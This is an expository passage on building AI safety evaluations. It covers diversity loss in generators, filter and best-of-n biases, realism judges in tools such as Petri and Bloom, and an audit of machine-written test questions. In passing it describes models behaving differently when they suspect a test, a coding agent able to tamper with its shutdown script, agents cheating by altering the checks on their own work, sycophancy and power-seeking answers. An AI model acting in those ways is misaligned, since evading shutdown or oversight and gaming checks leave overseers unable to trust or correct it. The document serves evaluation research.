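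The researchers also measured how much variety is lost. They sampled only from tokens labeled valid for the first two steps of an answer, then let the model continue normally. The average distance between answers rose to 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among settings that kept validity at 0.8 or higher, the best reached 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p, and 0.25 for top-p. Results varied widely between prompts, so the ranking is less certain than the averages suggest.

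### How small losses multiply

The earlier examples showed that small losses at each token multiply over a whole item. Banayeeanzade and colleagues formalize this in a theorem about cutoff rules, which keep the tokens above some rank. The rank can change at every step.

The theorem measures losses as negative logarithms, so that they add up instead of multiplying. A precision of 99 percent is a loss of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. A position is *hard* if any rule whose precision loss there is at most η must have a recall loss of at least ρ. Suppose that an item has at least m hard positions and that a rule keeps at least a share 1 − δ of all items valid. Then:

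share of valid items still reachable ≤ exp(−ρ × (m − ln(1/(1 − δ)) / η))

The bound applies when the expression in the outer brackets is positive. The precision losses over the whole item can total at most ln(1/(1 − δ)). Each hard position where the rule is lenient adds more than η to that total, so the rule can be lenient at only a limited number of them. At every other hard position it loses at least ρ of recall, and these losses also add up.

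For example, suppose the rule must exclude at least 10 percent of the valid continuations to keep 99 percent precision at any hard position, and the tester wants 95 percent of items to be valid. The rule can then be lenient at no more than five hard positions.

| Hard positions in an item | Valid items still reachable, at most |
|---|---|
| 20 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.005% |

This result is narrower than it looks. The theorem assumes that hard positions exist but does not show how many a real item has. The experiments covered only three consecutive tokens, whereas a test scenario may have hundreds.

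The theorem also assumes that the rule draws evenly from the tokens it keeps, as a sampler would at an extremely high temperature after the cut. Ordinary sampling draws in proportion to probability. In the earlier example with 50,000 nonsense tokens, an untruncated generator at T = 1 could reach every valid item and still wrote 98 percent of its 20-token items without nonsense. An even draw from the same tokens would produce almost only nonsense. The theorem therefore does not show that valid items become unreachable at ordinary settings, where they may just be very rare.

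Finally, the theorem counts exact strings, so the same situation may still appear in different wording, as the prison hospital did. The theorem also does not cover methods that use something other than rank, such as a filter that checks finished items or a change to the prompt.

### Too much weight at the top

The shape of the probability distribution would still be a problem even if every valid token ranked above every invalid one. In the models the researchers examined, probability falls steeply over the first few tokens and then very slowly over thousands of others. Because so many of the low-probability tokens are invalid, raising the temperature adds nonsense along with variety, as in the workplace example.

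A second theorem describes the cost. It assumes that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next, that the valid tokens occupy the top ranks, and that the number of valid choices at a position does not depend on the earlier text. If temperature is the only setting and validity is at least 1 − ε, then:

diversity ≤ exp(−m × c(ε))

Here m is the number of positions with at least two valid choices, and c(ε) approaches ln 2 as the validity requirement becomes stricter. In that limit, each such position at least halves the maximum diversity, so ten of them reduce it to about a thousandth. The researchers found the same pattern with random digits when they computed the probability of every valid sequence of two, three and four digits. Keeping longer sequences valid required a greater loss of diversity.

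Truncating before raising the temperature can remove this fault. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, setting the cutoff to the number of valid tokens and then raising the temperature produced only valid answers, with nearly perfect variety. The light truncation in the workplace example is the same remedy, but a tester who asks for scenarios does not know how many next words are valid.

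### What raters like

A *base model* has learned only to predict existing text. Developers then post-train it, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers, through either reinforcement learning or a more direct method called DPO.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of mode collapse to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. The paper calls this *typicality bias*. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), raters favored answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct.

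A standard formula shows why a mild preference can matter so much. Preference training ideally yields a model with these probabilities:

new p(answer) ∝ starting p(answer) × exp(reward / β)

The number β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting model. Now suppose that the reward consists of real quality plus α times the logarithm of the starting probability, which represents the raters' taste for the familiar. The formula becomes:

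new p(answer) ∝ starting p(answer)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

Among answers of equal quality, this is the same as lowering the temperature of whole answers. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the ratings are biased. Raising the sampling temperature would not exactly undo the change either, because it acts on single tokens rather than whole answers.

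Developers who replace human raters with models may not avoid the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favors predictable writing as a judge. Choosing a judge with less post-training therefore probably won't make a filter much more likely to accept unusual items.

### Where the variety goes

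Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety the most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA. But those questions are factual, and many should get the same answer every time. Skobelev and colleagues cite a comparison in which the largest loss came during fine-tuning in some model families and during DPO in others. They also cite a study in which reinforcement learning made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on the variety of answers to general instructions.

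*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a judge labeled eight features, including location, genre and the main character's name. The stories became more varied as base models got larger, but less varied as post-trained models did. The researchers' explanation is that larger models copy the narrow set of fine-tuning examples more exactly. In their own training runs, adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further.

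Because their data differed, Skobelev and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result, that more fine-tuning data brought variety closer to the human level. They fine-tuned four small models on real survey respondents' answers and on human solutions to programming problems. They measured repetition as the chance that two answers to the same prompt match or, for programs, as the average similarity between two solutions. On the surveys, three of the four models started with 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level of repetition, and all four ended close to the human level. On the programming problems, some models were too varied at first, and training reduced their variety toward the human level. In both studies, a model moved toward the variety of the examples it learned from.

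This suggests that a tester with access to real user requests could fine-tune the generator on them, which would bring the item distribution closer to the deployment distribution. Rare requests might still not appear at the right rate. In the workplace example, removing the prison altogether raises the chance that two scenarios share a setting by only 2 percent, so a generator could match people almost perfectly on this measure without ever writing about prisons.

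### Training variety back in

Several teams have tried to restore variety without losing the benefits of post-training. Some methods change which answers the model learns from. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, DivPO, that keeps good but rare answers and another, CRPO, that rewards novelty and surprise.

Springer and colleagues separate choosing a subject from writing about it. During pretraining, their model reads short tags before each passage, such as a topic, a location or a name. During fine-tuning, it learns to write answers that fit the tags, but its tag probabilities stay largely unchanged. To write, it draws tags at random and then follows them. With 2.5 billion parameters, the model recovered about 85 percent of the variety that standard fine-tuning had removed from stories. Accuracy changed little, averaging 62.3 percent instead of 62.4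 on nine knowledge and reasoning tests and reaching 36.4 percent instead of 35.4 on school mathematics. At one billion parameters, the average on the nine tests fell by 1.1 points. A tester cannot apply the full method to an existing generator because it requires tags in pretraining, and most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers left them out.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, worked with finished models instead. They trained each model on several deliberately different good answers to the same prompt and added random noise to its internal representation of a few special tokens. The model learned to use the noise to choose between answers, so new noise tends to produce a different answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of story prompts, where GEM is an earlier fine-tuning method designed to preserve variety:

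| Training | Diversity | Quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| GEM | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Quality did not visibly fall here, but the comparison with the released model favors the newly trained model, because its training also taught it to write better stories. Language models judged quality and embedding similarity measured diversity, so the scores do not show how many new ideas appeared. When the noise was added to the model with standard fine-tuning, which lacked the matching training, diversity rose to 33.4 but quality fell to 40.5.

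### From stories to safety items

None of these experiments generated safety tests. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues filtered inappropriate prompts out of *NoveltyBench*, and Jiang and colleagues used only non-toxic queries. Banayeeanzade and colleagues worked mainly with stories, jokes, poems, digits and states. The training remedies are also unproven for safety tests, because a model that writes more varied stories may not come up with more varied ways for an office assistant to fail.

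These mechanisms do not depend on the subject, though. Token probabilities multiply in a permit scenario as they do in a fairy tale, and the generators that write safety tests have usually gone through the same kinds of post-training. Repetition is therefore likely in safety tests too, but there could be more or less of it. The permit pipeline gave its generator sixteen failure descriptions with seven expert scenarios each, which probably made the drafts more varied than a bare request would have. But a scenario is much longer than a metaphor, so the generator has more chances to fall back on the typical choice. Safety training might also make a generator avoid some situations a tester needs.

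Suppose a generator of permit scenarios behaves like the models that wrote about time, and 80 percent of its items involve a missing fire inspection. Forged signatures appear in 0.5 percent of its items but in 5 percent of difficult real cases. A target model that misses every forged signature but handles everything else correctly will fail about 0.5 percent of the test and 5 percent of those real cases. Generating 100,000 items instead of 1,000 would make the 0.5 percent estimate more precise, but the estimate would still be only a tenth of the failure rate in those real cases.

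## Filtering and rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, the generator writes more candidates than the test needs, and the tester keeps only those that pass a check. The check may be a judge's score, a rule against duplicates or a person reading each item. It happens after generation, so it works even when the temperature is fixed. But filtering also affects how often each kind of situation appears in the test, which can change the failure rate substantially.

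### How a filter moves the failure rate

Let g(x) be the probability that the generator drafts item x, and a(x) the chance that this item passes the filter. The pass rate A is the average of a(x) over all drafts. The item distribution after filtering is then:

q(x) = g(x) × a(x) / A

Each item's new probability is its old probability times its chance of passing, a(x), divided by A so that the new probabilities add up to one. Under a fixed rule, a(x) is either 0 or 1 for every item. If the check involves chance, as with a judge whose scores vary, a(x) can also be anywhere in between.

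With f(x) as the failure probability of item x, the measured failure rate is the average of f before filtering. After filtering, it is the average of a × f divided by A. The covariance of a and f is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Substituting this gives:

rate after filtering − rate before filtering = covariance of a and f / A

Filtering raises the measured failure rate if the target model fails more often on accepted items than on rejected ones, which makes the covariance between acceptance and failure positive, and lowers the rate if the opposite is true. A filter that discards items at random wastes drafts but introduces no bias.

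Suppose 2 percent of a generator's drafts are unusual scenarios. The judge rates most of them as odd and passes only 20 percent, but it passes 80 percent of the ordinary ones. The target model fails on 10 percent of the unusual scenarios and 0.1 percent of the ordinary ones.

| | Unusual | Ordinary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| Chance of passing | 20% | 80% | 78.8% |
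| Share of kept items | 0.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Failure rate before filtering | 10% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Failure rate after filtering | 10% | 0.1% | 0.15% |

The covariance here is −0.116 percent. Dividing it by 0.788 gives a shift of about −0.15 percentage points, which halves the measured failure rate. The target model and its behavior on each item are unchanged.

Survey researchers know this problem well, because people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. *Big data, big problems* (2021), which discusses surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, uses an equivalent formula by Meng:

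error of the average = correlation × √((1 − p) / p) × standard deviation

Here p is the share of the population in the sample, which corresponds to the pass rate. The correlation is between being in the sample and the quantity of interest. It is only about −0.21 in the scenario example, so even a weak correlation between passing and failing can halve a small rate. Writing more drafts does not help, because all three terms stay the same.

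A tester can detect the problem by running the target model on a random sample of the rejected drafts. In the example, it would fail on 0.85 percent of them, more than five times the rate for the kept items. Weighting the two rates by the rejected and kept shares, 21.2 and 78.8 percent, gives the original 0.30 percent. If the tester can recognize the unusual scenarios, they can also discard ordinary ones at random until both kinds pass 20 percent of the time. This restores the original mix, but each kept item then takes five drafts instead of about 1.3.

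The building-permit pipeline has a partial safeguard of this sort. It keeps the same number of drafts for each kind of failure, so low scores do not reduce any kind's share. But the filter can still remove the stranger scenarios within each kind.

### What broken items do to a test

Despite this bias, an unfiltered test can easily be less accurate. Suppose a tenth of all drafts are broken and the rest have the same mix as before. If 5 percent of the broken items produce false failures, such as helpful replies to harmless requests, the unfiltered test shows a failure rate of 0.77 percent, while the rate for valid items is 0.30 percent. If the filter lets through a tenth of the broken items and treats valid ones as before, the measured rate is 0.22 percent, which is too low but much closer. A filter that caught as many broken items without rejecting any valid ones would give 0.35 percent.

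Broken items can also make a target model look too safe, because a confusing or implausible request may not elicit the unsafe behavior. Gupta and colleagues found this with Bloom when testing for self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favor itself when it should judge neutrally. They took 150 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and removed those that a judge had scored 7 or higher out of 10 for being unrealistic, being invalid as a test, or showing that the model had noticed the test. The measured rate of bias rose slightly. All three traits were more common in conversations without the bias, so the covariance between being kept and showing the bias was positive.

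This filter worked on finished conversations, which makes it harder to compare target models. If one model often remarks that it is being tested and another never does, the filter will leave them with different sets of scenarios, so their failure rates will not be measured on the same test.

The right cutoff for a quality filter depends on what its scores mean. In 2024, researchers audited the machine-written test questions that Anthropic had published two years earlier, and generated new ones with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini scored each new question from 1 to 10, and the team discarded everything below 7, which raised the average score from 8.1 to 8.5. The team decided against keeping only the 10s because that would have made the set much less varied and collecting enough questions far more expensive. It saved the rejected questions so it could check them for good ones.

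The scoring rules support the cutoff of 7. Scores up to 6 mostly describe faults, such as nonsense, a wrong answer key or a side issue that confuses the result. A sound question that asks a model directly about its preferences gets a 7. For an 8, the question must reveal the preference indirectly through a realistic situation, and for a 10 it must also be creative and highly realistic. A cutoff of 7 therefore removes mainly faulty questions, while a cutoff of 8 would also have removed every direct question, including the sound ones.

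### Screening for realism

Realistic test items matter because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, a language model called the auditor plays the user and simulates the software tools in a conversation with the target model. In *Petri 2.0* (2026), a classifier reads each of the auditor's messages before the target model sees it, and the auditor has to rewrite any message that looks too implausible.

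Anthropic tried the classifier on ten target models, alone and together with more realistic instructions for the auditor. For Claude models, it reports how much less often the models showed awareness of being tested:

| Change to Petri | Median relative drop in test awareness |
|---|---|
| More realistic instructions | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

These figures cover only suspicions that the models put into words. Rates of misbehavior stayed about the same for most target models, but several took less drastic action on their own initiative. The researchers read the conversations and found a likely explanation unrelated to safety. The more realistic conversations introduced the temptation later and surrounded it with mundane material, so some target models overlooked it.

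A bigger problem is that real events can look unrealistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge pairs of conversations and asked which was more likely to come from a real user. In one experiment where both were real, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to pick ordinary coding sessions as real and harmful requests as tests. Conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations fell in between. When the judge rated real conversations one at a time, it sometimes confidently labeled them as tests.

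Like the filter in the numerical example, a realism filter with this judge would pass ordinary scenarios and reject many of the odd or dangerous ones that a safety test most needs. The evidence comes from only 30 conversations, ten of each type, and the tendency was weaker when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge. Combining judges from different companies might therefore reduce the bias, but a judge cannot determine how common a strange situation is.

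Any realism cutoff strict enough to matter would discard most conversations from some scenarios. Kissane and colleagues tested one in which a coding agent learns that its operators are about to shut it down and could tamper with the shutdown script. Even when the auditor could use real system prompts, tools and code, the judge almost never mistook this scenario for a real conversation. It mistook a more detailed and realistic rewrite for one 15.0 percent of the time, and the rewrite combined with the real materials 19.3 percent of the time. The shutdown itself looks like a test, but it can't be removed because the scenario is meant to measure how the agent responds to it.

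Repairing items avoids some of this loss. In coding tests where the target model could cheat by altering the checks on its own work, using real materials raised the share of comparisons in which the judge was fooled from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. Anthropic has since released Dish, an add-on that runs Petri's tests with the target model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

Making the items more realistic did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated, so unrealistic items may distort results less than testers fear. But the researchers note that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested, and their improved items were still far from convincing enough to make a model almost certain they were real.

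### Keeping the best of several drafts

Instead of setting a cutoff, a tester can have the generator write n drafts and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling. Its effect depends on an item's rank. Let u be the share of all drafts that score lower than the item, so that u is 0.5 for a median item. The winner ranks below u only if all n drafts do, which has a probability of u^n. The rate at which this probability grows with u gives each item's weight:

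new probability = old probability × n × u^(n−1)

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves this for scores that vary continuously. For a finite list of items with different scores, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-n selects a given item, which is the chance that all n drafts score no higher than the item minus the chance that all score lower.

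| Item's rank by score | Weight, best of 2 | Weight, best of 4 | Weight, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 90th percentile | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Median | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 10th percentile | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.00000001 |

Best-of-10 sampling makes an item of median quality about fifty times rarer. If unusual scenarios make up 2 percent of drafts and are spread evenly across the lower half of the quality ranking, they will make up 1 percent of the test under best-of-2, 0.25 percent under best-of-4, and about 0.004 percent (one item in 25,600) under best-of-10.

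The KL divergence, a common measure of how far a distribution has moved, hides this loss. It takes the logarithm of each item's new probability divided by its old one and averages it over the new distribution, so items that have almost disappeared hardly count. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), best-of-n produces a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten drafts. Reversing the ratio and averaging over the original drafts gives n − 1 − log n, which is about 6.7 for ten drafts and 94 for a hundred.

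Like best-of-10 sampling, a hard cutoff at the 90th percentile uses ten drafts per kept item, but it is even stricter. It removes every draft below that percentile, whereas about 35 percent of the items in a best-of-10 test fall below it.

### Can a filter do better than a lower temperature?

An early experiment gave little support to the idea that filtering improves quality with less loss of variety than adjusting temperature does. Such an advantage might be expected because a judge reads a whole item, whereas temperature acts on one token at a time. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) trained a discriminator, a classifier that tells real text from machine-written text, on the output of a small news-writing model and kept only the sentences it rated as real. Even the best discriminator from a search of 100 trials could not change the text's quality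 or diversity much, so filtering did not improve the trade-off between them. The researchers advised against the method.

Filtering by probability worked slightly better. Caccia and colleagues kept the sentences to which the generator assigned the highest probability, which is close to lowering the temperature of whole items. At high quality levels, this preserved a little more variety than ordinary temperature did, but the time required grew exponentially as the threshold rose. It also rejects improbable items, so it is a poor choice for testers looking for rare situations.

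A filter can use only the distinctions its judge can make, and the discriminators of 2018 were much weaker than current language models. A modern judge would probably recognize broken items much better. It is less certain that it could also tell a strange but valid scenario from a faulty one, given how Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated real conversations.

### When the judge's scores vary

A judge may give the same item a 6 on one reading and a 7 on the next. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. They had a judge rate 30 replies from −10 to +10 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The judge scored every reply five times at each of three temperatures.

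| Judge's temperature | Average standard deviation of repeated scores | Rank correlation with the intended level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 1.01 | 0.88 |

The ranking was only slightly worse, but this test was easy. The replies were written to show three widely separated levels of sycophancy, and the researchers averaged the five scores before ranking the replies. A filter usually relies on a single score and often has to separate items that are nearly equal.

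On a scale from 1 to 10, the variation at a temperature of 1.0 would be roughly half a point. If it followed a bell curve, a question with a long-run average of 6.5 would pass a cutoff of 7 about 16 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0, it would almost never pass. Noise therefore gives borderline items a chance to enter the test, whether they are unusual or faulty. Resubmitting rejected items amplifies this effect. After five attempts, the same question would have a 58 percent chance of getting in.

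Noise also inflates the scores of the items that pass, because some of them passed only by luck. Part of the increase from 8.1 to 8.5 in the 2024 audit would probably disappear if the judge scored the surviving questions again.

Besides temperature, the choice of judge model affects how much scores vary. Gupta and colleagues had several judge models score each finished conversation five times for the behavior under test. Scores from Claude models, particularly Claude Sonnet 4, almost never changed. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially without extended reasoning. Averaging five independent scores reduces the standard deviation by more than half.

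### Duplicates and wrong labels

Removing near-duplicates reduces the share of common situations, because a new draft about a common situation is more likely to resemble one already in the set. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 permit scenarios involve a missing fire inspection, 5 involve forged signatures and the other 195 cover dozens of rarer themes. If the tester allows at most 100 scenarios per theme, 300 remain, and the share with forged signatures rises from 0.5 to 1.7 percent. With 10,000 drafts in the same proportions, the same limit would raise it to 2.4 percent, provided none of the rarer themes exceeds the limit. The number of drafts therefore affects the distribution of items even when the generator and its settings stay the same.

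Rewordings are a harder case, because two requests with the same meaning can have very different failure probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had Grok-3 reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective, and estimated how often several target models would give a harmful answer. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewording.

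Suppose only this one version out of 26 ever draws a harmful answer. A tester who keeps one version at random will measure a failure rate of 19 percent one time in 26, and practically zero otherwise. The result is correct on average, but any single test is badly wrong. Keeping all 26 versions and averaging their failure rates gives the correct 0.7 percent every time.

Multiple-choice tests also need a label check, which confirms that the answer marked as unsafe really is the unsafe one. If a target model gives the unsafe answer to 5 percent of questions and 10 percent of the labels are reversed, the measured rate is:

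0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 14%

The 2024 audit found whole categories with reversed answer keys. Many pipelines could cheaply check for such errors by having a second model label each question and discarding those on which the labels disagree. However, the models will also disagree about questions whose safe answer is debatable, so the check removes these along with the mislabeled questions and makes the test easier.

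### Keeping items because the target failed

Some test sets consist of items that have already drawn an unsafe reply. If a tester samples one reply to each draft from the target model and keeps only the drafts with unsafe replies, an item's chance of being kept, a(x), equals its failure probability, f(x). When the model answers the kept items again, its expected failure rate is the average of f² divided by the average of f, with both averages taken over the original drafts. For the unusual and ordinary scenarios in the first example, this rate is 6.7 percent, compared with 0.30 percent for the original drafts. About two thirds of the kept items are unusual.

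This kind of selection is useful for finding failures, but it can mislead. The target model failed on every kept item the first time and would fail on only 6.7 percent if tested again. A developer who retrained the model between the two tests might credit the training with a 93 percent reduction in failures, even if the training had no effect.

The selection also favors other models. A second model might fail 0.30 percent of the time on every item, unusual or ordinary. It would be as safe as the first on the original drafts but would look more than twenty times safer on the selected items.

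Selecting scenarios that one model fails can affect another model's results if the two share weaknesses. Anthropic recommends trying new Petri scenarios on several models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehaves more readily. This helps show whether a scenario can provoke the behavior being tested. It also means that Petri's absolute scores depend on the share of scenarios that can provoke it, which Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary".

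A pipeline can select for failure within a single conversation too. In Bloom, the model that plays the user continues until it reaches a turn limit or judges that the target has shown the behavior. When Gupta and colleagues allowed 25 turns in their tests for self-preferential bias, 45 percent of the conversations ended early because that model judged that the target had shown the bias. If a target had an independent 1 percent chance of failing on each turn, 22 percent of 25-turn conversations would contain at least one failure. That figure is correct as a rate per conversation, but a reader who took it for a rate per reply would overestimate the latter by a factor of 22.

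### Refusals as a hidden filter

A generator that refuses to write certain items also filters the test, often without anyone planning it. An item's chance of passing this filter is one minus its chance of being refused. Angell and colleagues chose Grok-3 for their rewordings because it refused less often than comparable models. It still refused to reword four requests about biosecurity, so the experiment covered 309 requests instead of 313.

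Losing 1.3 percent of the requests is harmless for many purposes, but it can hide failures. If a target model answered exactly those four harmfully and all the others safely, its true failure rate on the set would be 1.3 percent and its measured rate would be zero. Angell and colleagues reported the loss. A pipeline that automatically asks for more drafts until it has 1,000 would hide it, because the finished set would have the planned size.

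Refusals can be far more common when the generator has to write attacks. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85 percent of such requests, and uses its own fine-tuned generator instead. The requests a generator accepts are unlikely to be a random sample, and are probably the milder ones.

Counting refusals would miss cases where a generator complies but writes a tamer scenario than the tester wanted. Bloom tries to prevent refusals by explaining to the model at each stage the behavior under test and why it matters. If a generator still avoids a topic, the tester can switch to another model or have people write the items.

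## Varying the prompt instead of the randomness

A tester can get varied items by changing the request from one draft to the next, instead of filtering more drafts or raising the temperature. Suppose a generator writes about forged signatures 0.5 percent of the time when asked for "a permit scenario". If the tester asks for "a permit scenario with a forged signature", nearly every draft will contain one, even at a temperature of 0.

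If the tester uses prompt j with probability w(j), and the generator answers it with item x with probability g(x | j), the item distribution is:

q(x) = sum over all prompts j of w(j) × g(x | j)

The tester sets the weights w(j) directly. If 5 percent of the prompts ask for forged signatures, about 5 percent of the items will contain them.

Using k prompts can multiply the effective number of different items from a typical single prompt by at most k. This is because the entropy of the whole set equals the average entropy within one prompt plus a term for how much information an item gives about which prompt produced it, and that term is at most ln k. The prompts reach the maximum only if no two of them lead to the same item. Fifteen prompts that all lead to a missing fire inspection, for example, add almost no variety.

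### Ways to change the request

Prompts for generating test items usually include a few finished items as examples, and a tester can draw a new selection for each request. Researchers who audited Anthropic's 2022 test questions did this in 2024 when they generated replacements. For questions about power-seeking, they wrote ten examples and put five of them, chosen at random, in each prompt. Ten examples allow 252 selections, but two random selections share 2.5 examples on average, so the prompts remain similar.

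Each request also included one of fifteen variant prompts. Most of these set the form of a question and left its subject open. One called for a simple yes-or-no question, and others called for a long, complex setup or a particular historical period. A topic list instead sets the subject and leaves the form to the generator.

Another method is to request many items in one reply. Separate requests are independent, so each may produce the same typical item, whereas a generator writing a list can see its earlier items and avoid repeating them. But long lists can make the items worse. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text, found that raising the number of poems per reply from 1 to 20 increased diversity but lowered quality. *Gacha Decoding* (2026), which used a list method as a baseline, reports that stories shrank to single sentences unless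 the prompt set a target of 400 words. Such shortening would ruin a permit scenario whose difficulty lies in one line of the records.

Two-stage designs avoid this problem by having the generator list short ideas first and then develop each one in a separate request. *SimpleStrat* uses a related method, stratified sampling, which divides the possible answers into groups and draws from each. On questions with many valid answers, it covered up to five times as many of them. Its creative writing was about as varied at a temperature of 0 as at 1, so most of the variety must have come from the prompts.

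Small changes in wording may achieve much less. In experiments with book reviews and code, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to sampling or prompting did not remove the sameness of the models' outputs.

### The audit of Anthropic's 2022 questions

The audited collection contains about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as the desire for power and the willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. People wrote about a third of them, and language models wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked. Since both sets of questions cover the same categories, a target model should show about the same tendencies on each.

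The rate of answers showing the tested tendency differed between the human-written and machine-written questions by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The largest gap was on power-seeking, where Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25 percent of the human-written questions and 88 percent of the machine-written ones. Two developers who each used only one of the sets could have reached opposite conclusions.

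A labeling error may explain much of that gap. The audit found that the answer key for power-seeking was reversed, but did not specify whether the error affected the human-written questions, the machine-written ones or both. If only one set's key was reversed and the auditors had not yet corrected it, the gap would shrink from 63 points to 13. The true rates would be 25 and 12 percent if the error was in the machine-written set, or 75 and 88 percent if it was in the human-written set. A reversed key cannot explain the differences in most other categories, because the audit names only power-seeking and wealth-seeking as examples of the error.

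The machine-written questions had other faults. Some answer choices included hints such as "(CORRECT)" or "DON'T PICK THIS". Some records had answers but no question, others had several questions, and some identical questions appeared more than ten times. Human-written questions always ended with "Answer:" and had up to eight choices, while machine-written ones never ended that way and always had two choices. Such details can change a model's replies even when the meaning is the same.

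The human-written questions were not a reliable standard either. A judge model rated their quality at 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.1 for the machine-written ones. The auditors therefore did not treat every departure from the human questions as an error.

They then generated new questions with a different pipeline:

| | 2022 questions | 2024 replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Internal Claude model from 2022 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
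| Temperature | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Questions per request | 1 | 40 |
| Answer key | From a separate request | Written along with each question |
| Examples | Anthropic's own | Rewritten, with a reason for each question |
| Quality check | Spot checks by crowd workers | Judge model scores every question |

With these changes and a list of topics, the average gap between human-written and machine-written questions fell to 2 or 3 points. The topics were drawn from the human-written questions by a method that finds words that tend to occur together. For power-seeking, they included supervising others and the presidency of the United States. The accuracy of a simple classifier that used text embeddings to distinguish the two groups fell from 99 percent to 70 percent.

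The auditors could not narrow the gap this far without the topic list, so part of the original disagreement probably came from people and models writing about different subjects. But the auditors did not use the list for the final questions, because the human-written set did not cover every subject of interest and matching it would have left out the same subjects.

The audit cannot show what lowering the temperature from 1.4 to 1.0 contributed. A lower temperature would plausibly reduce stray tags and garbled questions, but so would a much better generator, a stricter output format or a judge that rejects faulty drafts. To isolate the effect, a tester would have to run the same generator with the old and new prompts at both temperatures and compare the four sets of output before filtering.

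Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for poems, testing three kinds of prompt on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. Asking for several poems with their probabilities consistently gave a better balance of quality and diversity than the other prompts. Changing the temperature could improve that balance further, which suggests that temperature and prompt variation can complement each other, at least for poems.

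Large batches also limited how many variant prompts the audit could use. The audit produced about 180 questions per category, which took five batches of 40, or a few more because the filter removed some questions. Each batch used only one variant prompt, so most of the fifteen variants may not have been used in a given category. Smaller batches would have allowed more variants but cost more.

Finally, the auditors checked whether each question could detect the tendency. They told GPT-4o mini to answer in the most power-seeking way possible, and then in the least. If the answer did not change, the question was often confusing or mislabeled, or its subject triggered a refusal. In most categories, the new questions allowed a wider range of answers. The new questions on self-awareness did poorly because many of the alternatives required the model to pose as a human, such as by saying that it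 loved spicy food. This check is useful for any pipeline that varies its prompts, because an unusual framing can produce a question that no longer measures what the tester intended.

### Bloom: scenarios first, conversations later

Bloom, the testing tool released in December 2025, uses a two-stage design within a four-step pipeline. In the *understanding* step, a model reads a description of the behavior under test and any example conversations, then explains how the behavior might appear. In *ideation*, a model writes detailed scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the target model. In *rollout*, a model plays the user and simulates any software tools. In *judgment*, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the failure rate is usually the share of conversations that score at least 7.

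A diversity setting controls what fraction of the items are separate scenarios. At 0.2, a set of 50 items contains ten base scenarios, each with four altered versions. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a newer implementation, lets the tester choose the alterations by name. Five scenarios with two alterations each produce 15 items. An alteration may change a trivial detail, such as the user's name, add emotional pressure, or introduce a user who claims authority. The scenarios are ordinary text files, so a tester can correct or delete them before running the test.

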